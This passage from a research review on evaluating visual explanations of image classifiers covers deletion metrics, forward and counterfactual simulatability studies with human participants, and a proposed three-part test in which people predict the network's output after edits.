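In the experiments, $A$ is the predicted class and $B$ is the strongest competing class in the same group. $f_A$ and $f_B$ are their probabilities, and $x_\alpha$ is the image with the map's top-ranked pixels blacked out, covering from 10% to 90% of the image. The map marks evidence for $B$ over $A$, so removing it should increase $f_A$ relative to $f_B$.

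This is an improvement because the score depends on both classes. But it tests the map for "Why $B$ rather than $A$?", the reverse of the question people usually ask about a prediction. It also measures $A$'s lead over $B$ rather than the change in that lead. If $A$ starts at 0.7 and $B$ at 0.2, a map that ranks an irrelevant patch of sky first keeps the lead near 0.5 until none of the patch is left. A positive score is therefore evidence that a map contains contrastive information only if it beats the score of a random ranking.

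In tests on four networks, a method called Iterated Integrated Attributions had the best scores. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it scored 25.07 on the two-class metric, against 22.64 for Grad-CAM and 13.48 for integrated gradients. It came third on one of the older metrics, which Elisha and colleagues take as a sign that the older metric is flawed. Their argument assumes that the method's maps separate the classes better, which is what a metric should establish. Three of the four researchers also helped invent the method.

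None of the four metrics covers counterfactual maps. For counterfactuals that are altered inputs, Stefanowski says there are no clear guidelines beyond checking validity, that is, whether the altered input gets a different label. Other measures score how small the change is, how few features it affects and how realistic the result is, and these goals can conflict. A map such as Counterfactual-CAM's can't be checked for validity until someone uses its highlighted region to edit the input.

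### Predicting the network's output

Simulatability is how well people can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits Hase and Bansal (2020) with distinguishing two versions. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the input, the output and the explanation, and predict the output for an altered input.

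| Test | What it measures | Question it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | How P's score changes as pixels go or return in ranked order | Why P? |
| Localisation | Whether the map falls on the object | None directly |
| Ratings | Which explanation people prefer | None directly |
| Forward simulation | Whether people can predict the output for an input | Why P? |
| Counterfactual simulation | Whether people can predict the output after a change | What if? |

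Counterfactual simulation also tests "Why P rather than Q?" if the change favours Q and people must say whether Q overtakes P.

Colin and colleagues (2022) used forward simulation to test saliency maps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without any explanation. In the first phase, one group also saw heat maps, another saw no maps, and a third saw uninformative maps, which mark whatever stands out visually. The uninformative maps made predictions worse. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that Colin and colleagues found no clear link between a map's correctness score and how well people predicted. On some datasets, people predicted worse with better-scoring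 maps.

Those maps also differed in appearance and complexity, so Baer and colleagues varied only correctness. Their 200 participants saw curves that each had a peak or a valley at a random place, hidden among similar bumps. A simulated AI assigned curves with a peak to Class A and curves with a valley to Class B. A heat map marked the place, but didn't show whether it was a peak or a valley. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more curves. Guessing would be right half the time.

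| Heat map's overlap with the right place | Mean accuracy | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between the top two groups was inconclusive, but accuracy was clearly lower in the 70% and 55% groups, where nobody scored above 75%. Even with perfect heat maps, some people did very well and others stayed near chance. This is strong evidence that many people can't work out the rule just from being shown the right place. But the experiment used curves and an artificial classifier, so its percentages may not hold for photographs.

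Counterfactual explanations have not done clearly better. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) gave 236 people house descriptions and an AI's price predictions. Each person received feature scores, a single counterfactual, a counterfactual with ranges of values, or no explanation. They later had to predict the AI's prices for other houses without the explanations, and no group did significantly better than the others.

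The ranges did help people estimate the true price while the AI's prediction was on the screen, and made them more willing to let the AI decide. Röber and colleagues regard the better estimates as improved understanding of the model. But the AI was usually more accurate than the participants, so they could have improved just by staying closer to its price. The later test, in which people predicted the AI's output themselves, is a better measure of their understanding.

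Some explanations made understanding worse. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, first without an explanation and then with one of three kinds. All three kinds raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard. But among managers who knew little about AI, counterfactual explanations lowered the average number of correct answers to five factual questions from 2.93 to 2.36. Lists of important features raised the average from 1.98 to 3.35 among those who knew most, but that group's unusually low starting score probably exaggerates the gain. The questions were about reading the dashboard, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether explanations help people predict a model. In a loan task, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*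 (2025) also found lower understanding with counterfactual explanations than with feature-based ones.

Researchers now often use language models in place of human participants. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) asked five of them to predict another model's answers to altered prompts. That model's own explanations gave them no advantage. After researchers trained the model to explain itself, its explanations helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because it often gave confident, specific counterfactuals that were wrong. Such experiments cost less than tests on people but can't replace them, because a language model can predict well without using the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns.

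### Several explanations at once

None of these experiments gave people correlation, counterfactual and contrastive explanations of the same decision, so we can't tell from them whether the three work better together. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) comes closer by adding a written explanation to SHAP scores. The judge then predicted whether changing the three most influential features would raise a forecast, lower it or leave it about the same. Accuracy was 53.3% with the scores alone and 57.9% with both, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

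The paper compares these results with a guessing rate of 33.3%, because there were three possible answers. But the right answer was "higher" in 28 of the 60 cases, so someone who always said "higher" would have scored 46.7%. Compared with that score, the explanations helped much less than they seemed to.

The evidence that more explanation overloads people is also thin. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports a user study in which the amount of information did not significantly affect performance. But counterfactual questions take effort. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), people took about 113 seconds to answer a counterfactual question about a recommender system and about 50 seconds to predict an ordinary output, and the explanations hardly changed these times. Three maps would add to that effort, so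 a test should record time as well as accuracy.

### A proposed three-part test

The test below is our own proposal. Participants see a photograph, the network's label P, a named rival Q and an explanation. They then predict what the network will output after each of three edits:

| Part | Edit | Question it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Show one region and hide everything else | Why P? |
| Remove | Hide that region and show everything else | What if P's evidence were absent? |
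| Alter | Change that region towards Q, for example using part of a photograph of Q | Why P rather than Q? |

For each edit, participants choose between P, Q and "something else". In the third part, they also say whether Q now scores higher than P, because Q can overtake P even when a third class scores highest. The experimenters should choose the regions before they compute any explanation, so that no method influences which edits participants see. They should also select edits so that each of the three answers is right equally often in each part, which means that always giving the same answer scores one third. Repeating the test with black, blurred and realistic fillings would show how much the results depend on how removed regions are filled.

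Five groups would take the test under the same time limit:

- One group sees no explanation.
- One sees only the correlation map.
- One sees all three maps.
- One sees three maps that belong to a different photograph.
- One sees no maps but can run the network on three edits of their own choice, excluding the ones in the test.

The first group shows how much people can predict from the photograph and the label alone. The fourth shows whether any gain comes from the content of the maps or just from people attending more closely. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group, answering 20 questions each, would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 9 percentage points. On that basis, this test would need about 250 people and 20 questions in each part.

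We should score each question separately and also count how often someone gets all three right for the same photograph, because an average could hide total failure on one question. If people were right 69% of the time on each question, as in Baer and colleagues' best group, and their errors were independent, they would get all three right 33% of the time. Guessing would get all three right about 4% of the time.

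The test can separate good explanations from bad ones. The AND and OR classifiers have identical Shapley maps, so people who see only those maps would get one of the two "remove" questions wrong. People who see the complete reasons could get both right.

The fifth group is the most demanding comparison. If three runs of the network help people predict the effects of other edits better than three maps do, people would be better off with the network than with the maps. An explanation would be worth having if it let people answer many what-if questions more accurately or faster than they could with a few runs of their own.
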